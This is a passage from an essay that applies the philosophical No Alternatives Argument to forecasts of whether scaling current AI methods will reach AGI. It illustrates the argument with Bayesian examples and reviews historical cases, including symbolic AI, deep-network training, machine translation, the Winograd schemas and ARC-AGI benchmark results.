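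Dawid and colleagues also extend the proof to allow for infinitely many alternatives. The result still holds as long as we aren't certain that there are infinitely many.

### From theories to missing ingredients

Dawid and colleagues did not write about AI, so the following adaptation is not theirs. Let *T* be the claim that current methods are enough to reach AGI at an affordable cost. Let *Y* be the smallest number of further ideas needed, and *D* the difficulty of identifying them. *F* is again the fact that nobody has shown any candidate to be necessary.

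In physics, *T* and *Y* are separate questions, because the number of rivals a theory has doesn't settle whether it is adequate. In AI they are the same question, because current methods are enough exactly when the number of missing ideas is zero. This makes the first and fourth assumptions true by definition. It also means that the theorem's main result adds little to Bayes' rule, which already implied that *F* favours the view that nothing is missing. The useful part of the model for AI forecasters is its treatment of difficulty.

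The argument is also weaker for AI because a physicist who uses it has a theory that already solves the problem, while supporters of current AI methods do not yet have a solution, since those methods have not produced AGI. Scaling could be the best available approach and still not lead to AGI. This limits the argument some people might make instead, that scaling is the only approach to AI that works because every other approach has fallen behind. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), which discusses the argument's use in physics, notes that cautious scientists seldom claim more than that their theory is the best of the alternatives, or the only remaining option.

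A physicist can also refute a claim that there are no alternatives by producing one, which other physicists can then check against the data. Proposing an ingredient isn't enough to refute the claim that AI lacks nothing, because researchers may find a substitute for it. If any of several ideas could fill a gap, none of them is necessary, so *F* is no evidence against that gap.

The count also depends on what people assume. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, quotes the physicist Carlo Rovelli's remark that supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, also consider their theory the "only game in town". Each group is right if we accept its assumptions about which principles a theory must respect. Similarly, two AI forecasters can agree about the technology but disagree about how many ideas it lacks, because they assume different targets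 or budgets.

### A failed search also suggests that the problem is hard

Dawid and colleagues warn that failure to find an alternative can also support the conclusion that the problem is too difficult for current science, perhaps more than it supports the theory. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has to compare the two, and the result depends on the probabilities they started with. Dawid later put the rival explanation more bluntly in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), writing that the scientists may not have been "diligent or clever enough".

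Suppose a forecaster starts with a 0.3 probability that AI lacks nothing. If something is missing, she thinks it equally likely to be easy or hard to identify. Researchers would fail to identify an easy ingredient with probability 0.2 and a hard one with probability 0.9. If nothing is missing, they are certain to fail. The total probability of failure is

0.30 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.685

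Dividing each term by this total gives her new probabilities. (The inputs are illustrative.)

| Possibility | Before the search | Chance that nobody identifies it | After the search fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 0.30 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Something is missing and easy to identify | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Something is missing and hard to identify | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.46 |

She should become more confident that nothing is missing, but also more confident that something is missing and hard to identify. The second possibility is now slightly more likely than the first. Both have become more likely because a missing ingredient that is easy to identify has become less likely. The field's failure can therefore be evidence both that scaling is enough and that the problem is obscure.

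Which conclusion gained more depends on how one measures support, a problem that Dawid and colleagues mention. The probability that the search is hard, whether or not there is anything to find, rises from 0.50 to 0.68, a gain of 18 percentage points, compared with 14 for the claim that nothing is missing. In proportion, however, the claim that nothing is missing gained more (46% against 36%). A forecaster can avoid this problem by looking at the final probabilities.

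These numbers depend heavily on how hard she expected the search to be. The probability that nothing is missing would have risen to 0.56 if she had given a missing ingredient a 0.2 chance of being hard to identify, but only to 0.36 if she had given it a 0.8 chance.

Further failures are also weaker evidence than the first. If a second, equally thorough search fails too, and the difficulty is the only thing the two searches have in common, the probability that nothing is missing rises from 0.44 to 0.50. That is a gain of 6 points, compared with 14 from the first search. The first failure had already made an easy missing ingredient unlikely, and if the ingredient is hard to identify, she would expect the second search to fail anyway. If "hard" meant that nobody could ever identify the ingredient in advance, no number of failed searches could raise her probability above 0.46. So the number of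 years that researchers have spent without an answer is a poor measure of the evidence. It would matter more if they had begun to search in ways that could find what earlier searches would have missed.

### Do more missing ideas mean a harder search?

The second assumption, that the difficulty of finding missing ideas is independent of how many there are, is doubtful for AI. The less people understand intelligence, the more ideas AI probably lacks and the harder those ideas probably are to recognise. Having several ideas missing can also make each one harder to identify. If a system lacks five ideas, adding one may improve it very little, and researchers may conclude that idea was useless.

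Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need this assumption. The assumption isn't needed for AI because, if nothing is missing, *F* is certain at every level of difficulty. *F* therefore still favours "nothing is missing", but the relation between number and difficulty affects what else a forecaster should conclude.

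Suppose, with the same figures as before, that AI lacks either nothing, one idea that is easy to identify, or five that are hard to identify. After a failed search, the probability that nothing is missing still rises from 0.30 to 0.44. But the expected number of missing ideas also rises, from 2.1 to 2.4, because the failure makes it much less likely that exactly one is missing. Dawid and colleagues proved that a failed search lowers the expected number of alternatives if failure is less likely when there are more of them. Their result doesn't apply here, because failure is more likely with five missing ideas than with one. After the search, a forecaster would assign a higher probability to reaching AGI by scaling alone, but would also expect a longer delay if scaling is not enough.

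### Does a large effect need contrived probabilities?

The philosopher of physics Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem can't guarantee more than negligible support for a theory, and so can't do what Dawid wants, which is to justify real confidence in theories that nobody can test. According to Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Menon thinks the effect is significant only if people choose their starting probabilities in an implausible, "gerrymandered" way.

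A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose scientists have a 10% chance of finding any given alternative, independently of the others, and that *H* and its alternatives are all equally likely to be right. If every number of alternatives from zero to four is equally likely, a failed search raises the probability of *H* from 0.46 to 0.50. If instead there are either no alternatives or exactly fifty, with equal probability, the same search raises it from 0.51 to over 0.99, because scientists would almost certainly have found at least one of fifty. A weak search therefore has a large effect only if we assume that there are either no alternatives or many, which seems hard to justify.

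Dawid replies that people in a successful research field can plausibly hold the starting probabilities needed for a significant effect. This may be true in particle physics, where theories have to satisfy strict mathematical conditions. A physicist might therefore have good reason to expect very few alternatives, or none.

AI forecasters can't appeal to comparable conditions. If they think that every number of missing ingredients from zero to four is equally likely, and that researchers have a 10% chance of identifying each one, then *F* raises the probability that nothing is missing from 0.20 to 0.24. To get a much larger effect, they would have to show either that researchers are better at identifying missing ingredients or that AI lacks a great many if it lacks any. Nobody who expects scaling to succeed has argued for the second, and it would be odd if they did. Menon's objection is therefore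 more serious for AI than for physics.

### An empiricist objection

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, criticises the fourth and fifth assumptions. He asks why a theory's probability should depend on how many alternatives it has. Dawid and colleagues say that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to choose the right theory, so they are more likely to have chosen it if there are fewer to choose from. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists don't pick theories at random. Counting their choice of *H* in its favour relies on their authority, which is already a kind of support other than testing. An empiricist who thinks that only tests can support a theory would reject this from the start, so in his view the proof begs the question.

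He also offers a counterexample in which ten theories each have a probability of 0.1. The first five imply some background claim and the other five rule it out, so the background claim has a probability of 0.5. Scientists then discover that the first theory is false. This lowers the probability of the background claim to 0.44, and van Basshuysen argues that we should treat the drop as further evidence against the four remaining theories that imply it. By his calculation, each falls to about 0.099, even though it now has one fewer alternative.

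The calculation counts the same evidence twice. The background claim became less likely only because the first theory is false, and rescaling the other nine probabilities to 0.111 each already accounts for that. Van Basshuysen's final probabilities also add up to slightly more than one. His broader point still holds, because when scientists rule out a theory, they usually also learn why it failed, and the reason may count against the remaining theories.

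The main objection fails against the AI version because whether current methods are enough depends, by definition, on the number of missing ideas. Nobody has to appeal to researchers' authority to establish this. An empiricist could still object that *F* is a poor substitute for a direct test. That objection is stronger in AI than in string theory, since AI developers can build larger systems and see what they do.

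### Darwin's unconceived alternative

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, gave a historical reason to distrust the argument in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after ruling out every rival they could think of, when another that no one had thought of fitted the evidence just as well. This is the problem of unconceived alternatives. According to Muntean's (2022) summary in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, the mere existence of alternatives that scientists can't grasp weakens our trust in the theory they have.

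One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and produce the corresponding parts of the offspring. In this theory, a daughter resembles her mother because the mother's body made the particles that formed her. Stanford argues that Darwin overlooked a class of explanations in which mother and daughter resemble each other because both developed from the same hereditary material. Later biologists adopted an explanation of this kind.

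Darwin had worked on heredity for decades, so he didn't miss the idea for lack of effort. The idea is also easy to state once someone has thought of it. In the theorem's terms, Stanford claims that failure is likely even when alternatives exist. If he is right, the No Alternatives Argument still works but provides only weak evidence.

Mizrahi, in *An absurd consequence of Stanford's new induction over the history of science*, describes Stanford's argument as an inference from past to present. Past scientists typically failed to think of alternatives to their successful theories, so present scientists probably fail too, and we should not believe our best theories to the extent that we reached them by eliminating rivals. Supporters of scaling argue in a similar way when they point out that one supposed barrier after another has been overcome and conclude that none remain.

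### Taking the probabilities from past success

Dawid and colleagues use history in the opposite way. They propose estimating the number of alternatives to a new theory from how similar theories have fared. If those theories had had many alternatives, scientists would usually have picked a wrong one, and its predictions about things nobody had yet observed would have failed. So if a field's theories keep passing their tests, they probably had few alternatives. We can then use that estimate as a starting point for a new theory in the same field.

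This could overcome the difficulty problem, because being bad at finding alternatives can't explain why scientists' predictions keep succeeding. Suppose a theory without known rivals passes its test 80% of the time if there are few alternatives, and 20% of the time if there are many and scientists are bad at finding them. Someone who at first thinks both explanations are equally likely, then sees three such theories pass, should favour the first by 64 to 1. Dawid considers the Higgs particle a particularly strong case of physicists trusting a theory for such reasons and being right.

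The method works only if the new theory belongs with the old ones. Wolf argues that cosmic inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast, gets little support from the past success of particle physics and cosmology. In his strongest examples, well-tested theories and evidence left physicists almost no alternative to the new theory. Inflation explains several puzzles elegantly, but it does not follow from established physics in that way. The step from current AI to AGI seems more like inflation, since no established theory of learning implies that a system that does well on today's tasks will go on to do original research.

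Dawid accepts that a lack of alternatives is not significant support by itself. He also wants evidence from past success or from unexpected explanations, where a theory devised for one problem turns out to solve others. He reasons that if only a few theories are possible, each will have to solve many problems. Similarly, AI developers trained networks to predict text, and the same networks turned out to translate languages and write programs. We would expect this if a small number of ideas account for most of intelligence. But it doesn't show that developers already have all of those ideas, because the tasks at which models still fail could depend on a single missing one.

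### How much Stanford's argument shows

Mizrahi replies to Stanford that a parallel argument applies to philosophy. Past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to their favourite positions, so present philosophers probably do too. Anyone who accepts Stanford's reasoning would then have grounds to doubt his conclusion. The reply is clever, but it doesn't show how often searches fail. And a general warning that people overlook things can be correct even if it also applies to the person giving it.

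Dawid's answer is more substantial. If unlimited theories could fit our evidence, we would have no reason to expect ours to predict anything new correctly. Yet people rely on such predictions, and they are usually right to. We must therefore already believe that some fields have few unconceived alternatives. Stanford's cases show that this belief can be wrong, so we have to judge each field by its own record. For AI, that means looking at how often researchers named a requirement before someone met it.

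Stanford's argument also applies less directly to AI than it might seem. His history concerns better theories that nobody had thought of, and AI researchers will very likely think of better methods than their current ones. But a better method is not a missing ingredient if the old method would also have reached AGI at an affordable cost. Steamships, for example, replaced sailing ships on the Atlantic, but sailing ships had been crossing it for centuries. To support the view that something is missing, a sceptic needs examples of technologies that could not work at all until someone had an unforeseen idea, and Stanford was not trying to provide those.

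In reply to his critics, Dawid argues in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020) that anyone who takes this kind of support seriously has a reason to pursue alternative research programmes rather than suppress them. The same is true of AI, because the field's failure to find anything else provides less evidence the more it commits to scaling.

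## What the history of AI shows about named and unlisted requirements

Since the 1950s, people have made claims about what machines lack, and AI has advanced far enough for us to check some of them. People often described an obstacle years before anyone overcame it, but they were much worse at predicting how it would be overcome.

### Symbolic AI, 1956 to 1973

Most early AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines could already think, learn and create. The talk was joint work with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They thought they had the elements of a theory of how people solve problems that have no reliable procedure. In this theory, people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to pick promising steps,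 and Simon and Newell held that any large, fast computer could do the same. They admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", one of which was their own program for proving theorems in logic.

Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints four predictions that Simon made in 1957. He predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true.

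Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources and found real overconfidence, but also some exaggeration by later writers. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But he denied the most extreme forecast attributed to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying this in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article that also misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald". Simon's confidence was far from universal. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

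Two obstacles caused most of the setbacks. One was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step a program looks ahead. If a chess player has 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten moves. The other was programs' lack of common sense. People know an enormous number of ordinary facts and can usually tell which ones matter.

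Researchers knew about both obstacles early on. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky estimated that a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess, and warned that better hardware alone would not solve the problem. He hoped that pattern recognition, learning and planning would reduce the search. In *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he gave in December 1958, McCarthy pointed out that no program could yet do some kinds of verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do. His example was working out how to get from his desk to the airport.

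Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher in the audience, asked in *Discussion of the Paper* how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few it needed. He thought this was many orders of magnitude harder than the logic problems Simon and Newell were working on. McCarthy replied that the conceptual difficulties already arose in small examples, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity.

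Dreyfus (1965) developed the objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* with the example of betting on a horse race. He wrote that people usually need to know only the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

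The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He blamed the combinatorial explosion for many of the field's disappointments and found that programs worked only when programmers gave them a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. The report damaged confidence in British AI research for almost a decade. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that the field had recognised the explosion from the beginning and had invented heuristics to reduce it, though he conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics.

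Other researchers had described both obstacles in print or in public within about three years of the talk, so Simon and Newell did not fail because of something nobody had thought of. They also had a remedy in mind, but they greatly overestimated it.

Their critics did no better at predicting what would work. Dreyfus held that there would always be chess games that people could win and machines could not. McCarthy expected master-level play to depend on programs that could recognise patterns he called "chess ideas". But IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on special chips that examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Minsky was right that a program would have to cut down the search, since Deep Blue skipped many lines of play that could not affect the result. But it did not need to understand chess as people do.

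Common sense took longer, and most of the progress came from neural networks that learned from text. Dreyfus had thought that using natural language would require an entirely different kind of computer. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who hoped for a machine that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That description fits neural networks fairly well, but today's networks run on digital computers.

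### Training deep networks, 1969 to 2012

A neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable weights. The perceptrons of the late 1950s had only one layer of trainable weights. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks have severe limits.

For example, suppose a unit with two inputs should switch on only when exactly one input is on. It adds a weight *a* if the first input is on and *b* if the second is on, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Both *a* and *b* must exceed *t* for either input alone to switch the unit on. When neither input is on, the total is zero, so *t* must be at least zero for the unit to stay off. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on, whatever weights are chosen.

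A hidden layer of units between the inputs and the output fixes the problem, but nobody had a good general way to train one. Minsky and Papert wrote of their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that researchers should test it. They had identified what was missing, a way to train networks with several layers, and doubted that anyone would find it. According to a standard textbook history that Muehlhauser cites, research funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing.

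The method that eventually worked was backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986). They replaced the all-or-nothing units with smooth ones, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The method works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it in this kind of learning in 1974. The missing idea therefore existed for more than a decade before most of the people who needed it noticed it.

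Backpropagation worked well with one or two hidden layers and usually badly with more. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student, explained why in 1991. The correction for a weight in an early layer is a product that includes a factor for each later layer. For a common kind of smooth unit, this factor is a weight multiplied by a slope that never exceeds ¼. If the weights are about 1, ten layers shrink the correction to at most (¼)¹⁰, or roughly a millionth, of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn.

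In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got round this by training one layer at a time, without labels, to model the output of the layer below, and then adjusting the whole network together. (People call the layer-by-layer stage pretraining too, but a language model's pretraining adjusts all its layers at once.) Their network misread 1.25% of the handwritten digits in a standard test. Many researchers concluded that deep networks needed layer-by-layer pretraining. Yann LeCun had already provided a counterexample, having trained networks with several layers using backpropagation alone since the late 1980s. But his networks used the same weights at every position in an image, so researchers could regard them as a special case.

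The supposed requirement lasted about six years. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed that much of the trouble came from the random weights used at the start of training. They chose starting weights with variance 2/(*n* + *m*) for a layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs, which kept signals from fading or growing as they passed through the network. That year, Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained large, plain networks on a graphics processor, a chip designed for video games. They used ordinary backpropagation and slightly distorted copies of the training images, and cut the error on the digits to 0.35%.

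In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported good results from networks of rectified units without pretraining. A rectified unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so it does not shrink the correction passed back through it during training.

The turning point for most of the field was the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognising photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a deep network on 1.2 million labelled images with two graphics processors. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They wrote that they had left out unsupervised pretraining, a supposed requirement, "even though we expect that it will help". Their result showed that they could do without it.

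Hinton later gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people for so long. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers used bad starting weights and the wrong kind of unit. A supporter of scaling can fairly point out that the first two reasons concern only the amount of data and computing speed. Cireșan's team did very well at recognizing handwritten digits with older, smooth units, so the newer ones were not always necessary.

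But nobody in 1995 would have listed "a different kind of unit" as a requirement for intelligence. Researchers had tried rectified units in the 1960s without seeing what they could do for deep networks. The problem of fading corrections was a known unknown after 1991, but some of the things that helped solve it were on nobody's list for almost 20 years.

### Machine translation and the box in the pen

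Two years after his exchange with McCarthy, Bar-Hillel made his objection more precise in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." An English reader sees at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out.

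Other researchers hoped that a program could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands things like the relative sizes of boxes and pens. In his examples, the pen in "the pen was in the inkstand" is for writing, but the pen in "the inkstand was in the pen" is an enclosure. Both sentences use the same words, so a program that only noted that "inkstand" appeared near "pen" would get one of them wrong.

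His colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, ten and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do the same. He also warned against measuring progress by how much of the job was done. He estimated that the methods of the time would leave at least five or six words ambiguous in an average 20-word Russian scientific sentence. He thought the last 20% of the work would take many times as much effort as the first 80%, and that a few per cent could never be done.

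Bar-Hillel seemed to be right for decades. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1966 that translation research had produced very little of use, and Lighthill repeated the verdict in 1973. Around 1990, researchers at IBM stopped trying to write translation rules and instead estimated probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. This was close to an approach Bar-Hillel had rejected. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which he attached his argument, has a section on the overestimation of statistics. Statistical systems became widely useful, but they chose words based largely on the neighbouring words and were weak on sentences like his.

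Neural networks became the leading approach to machine translation in the mid-2010s. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced attention to neural translation, which lets a network learn which source words matter most for each word it produces. In 2017 researchers at Google built a translation system, the Transformer, almost entirely around attention, and it became the basis of today's language models. Nobody reading Bar-Hillel's argument in 1960 could have listed attention as the thing to look for.

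Today's language models usually translate the toy-box sentence correctly, but this is weak evidence of their ability, because the sentence is famous and they have probably read explanations of it. Their performance on new text is better evidence. In a large 2024 comparison of translation systems, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best in most of the language pairs tested. The report's title still described machine translation as "not solved yet".

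Bar-Hillel claimed that good translation requires knowledge of the world and that no machine could have enough of it. The second claim was wrong, but the first is harder to judge. If a network has learned from text that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, and uses this when it translates, then the requirement was real and training met it without anyone writing an encyclopedia. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis predicts this kind of outcome. If the network instead relies on subtler associations between words, it has avoided the requirement. To find out, a researcher could write many new pairs of sentences like Bar-Hillel's inkstand examples, which use the same words with different meanings, and test whether a system translates both sentences in each pair correctly.

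### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, proposed almost exactly this kind of test in 2011, though he used pronouns. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in the 1970s. In a typical question, the machine must work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, and both versions contain nearly the same words, so Levesque expected that a machine would need common sense to answer reliably.

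In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern required test questions that people would find easy but that nobody could answer by counting which words tend to occur together. They wrote that "having full access to a large corpus of English text might not help". In 2016 a contest offered $25,000 to a system that came close to human performance, but nobody won the money. The best entry got 58% right, compared with about 45% for guessing.

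Language models then improved very quickly on a standard set of 273 questions:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's group of language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on similar sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |

Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le simply replaced the pronoun with each possible answer in turn and chose the sentence to which their models gave the highest probability. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues got the 90% by further training RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, on WinoGrande, their new collection of about 44,000 similar problems. Access to a large corpus of English text turned out to help a great deal.

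It was still unclear whether the models had acquired common sense. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 13.5% of the 273 questions could be answered from ordinary word associations. If a tree falls on a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, "it" is easy to guess because "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees. Sakaguchi's team had filtered WinoGrande itself to remove many such clues, and their best model scored 79.1% on it, while people scored 94.0%.

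In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave a system credit only if it answered both versions of a question correctly, which cuts the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%. Under this rule, popular language models without extra training did no better than chance. Elazar's team concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on similar questions.

OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3, which scored 88 to 90%, had also seen 132 of the schemas during training, although in a different format. But its score was only 2.6% lower on the questions that OpenAI's check did not find in the training data, so memorised answers can explain little of the result.

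In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis and Morgenstern, with Vid Kocijan and others, accepted that machines had beaten the test but argued that they had done so without achieving common-sense reasoning. That was a reasonable verdict on the models of 2019, but less useful as a guide to the future. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only five examples, largely because its developers had used more text and more computing power, the same method that had produced the dubious 90%. Machines can pass a test before they have the ability it was meant to measure, and the method they passed it with can later supply much of that ability.

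### ARC-AGI, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a test that developers could not beat by collecting more training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a high score on any fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve one with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced.

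His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle is meant to be new to the solver. Chollet thought deep learning could not adapt to such novelty. He favoured adding program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. In 2024 he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with over $1 million in prizes, because they thought larger language models would not be enough.

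The scores below come from hidden puzzles or games, except where the table gives other conditions. "Semi-private" puzzles are unpublished, but testers send them to outside companies' models.

| Date | Version | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Winner of the first public contest | About 20% | Search through combinations of hand-written operations |
| 2024 | 1 | GPT-4o | 5% | Semi-private, direct answers |
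| June 2024 | 1 | GPT-4o with Greenblatt's program search | 43% | Semi-private, thousands of candidate programs per puzzle |
| December 2024 | 1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% | Semi-private, after training on public ARC puzzles |
| December 2024 | 1 | The same preview | 87.5% | 172 times as much computation |
| April 2025 | 1 | Released o3, medium setting | 53% | Semi-private |
| February 2026 | 1 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 per puzzle |
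| July 2026 | 1 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | Checked by ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | 1 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | OpenAI's own figure |
| March 2025 | 2 | Reasoning models at launch | Single digits | Semi-private |
| Late 2025 | 2 | Winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | Private puzzles, tight limit on computation |
| December 2025 | 2 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | Semi-private |
| February 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | Semi-private |
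| February 2026 | 2 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Semi-private |
| March 2026 | 3 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | 0.5% | Semi-private games |
| July 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private games |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's standard software |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Software using OpenAI's context-management features |

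Version 2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, though the average participant solved about 60%. Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score reflects both how many games a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

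Chollet was largely right about the language models he was criticising. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 as its largest model so far, was not a reasoning model and scored only about 10% on version 1. The large jump came with o3, which was a reasoning model. Chollet accepted in December 2024 that o3 was a genuine advance in adapting to unfamiliar tasks. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning much as program synthesis searches through programs. OpenAI did not confirm this, and some of its researchers described o3 as an ordinary language model with further reinforcement learning.

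So developers seem to have supplied the general ability that Chollet named, at least for these puzzles, mostly without using the method he recommended. Greenblatt showed that Chollet's method could also work. He had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. Two quite different approaches each raised scores well above those of a language model answering directly, so neither was necessary for that improvement.

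It is less clear whether the systems meet Chollet's own definition, which concerns efficiency, so skill counts for less when it comes from a lot of practice and computation. The o3 preview trained on public puzzles of the same type, then made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to reach 87.5%. The games in version 3 were supposed to be harder to prepare for, yet the best score on the standard software rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months.

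GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other companies' models. The 99.9% result used software with OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. If changing that software is enough to close most of the remaining gap, much of what Astra lacked on the standard version was probably a good way of keeping track of earlier events, which looks more like engineering than a missing idea about intelligence. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

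### Comparing the cases

| Requirement | Named beforehand? | Necessary for the result? | What produced the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting down the search in chess | Yes, by 1961 | Yes, since nobody can search every game | Skipping irrelevant lines, with very fast chips |
| Human-like pattern recognition in chess | Yes, by the 1970s | No | The same |
| Common-sense knowledge | Yes, in 1958 | Probably, but not as a list of stored facts | Networks trained on text |
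| A way to train several layers | Yes, in 1969 | Yes, though not necessarily backpropagation | Backpropagation |
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | Yes, in 2006 | No | Data, graphics processors and small technical changes |
| Better starting weights and rectified units | No | Not shown | The same |
| World knowledge in translation | Yes, in 1960 | Probably | Networks trained on text |
| Common sense in Winograd schemas | Yes, in 2011 | Not for a score of 90% | Language models with practice on similar questions |
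| Adapting to new puzzles | Yes, in 2019 | Probably, in some form | Reasoning at length, learned by reinforcement |
| Explicit program search | Yes, in 2019 | No | The same |

Someone had named nine of these ten requirements beforehand, but 90% isn't a reliable estimate of how much of what AI needs people name in advance. The figure depends on how finely one divides the cases and which ones one remembers to include. For example, none of the critics had listed attention, the huge supply of text on the internet or the cheap graphics chips funded by video game sales, though all three helped produce these results. Adding them would lower the figure to nine out of 13, or 69%.

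The cases are also famous. People remember Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus because they made striking claims about a problem that turned out to matter. Many other people must have announced requirements that nobody has thought about since. More importantly, every case ends in success, at least on a particular test. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, its discovery can't appear in any history written so far, so these cases can't show how many obstacles remain.

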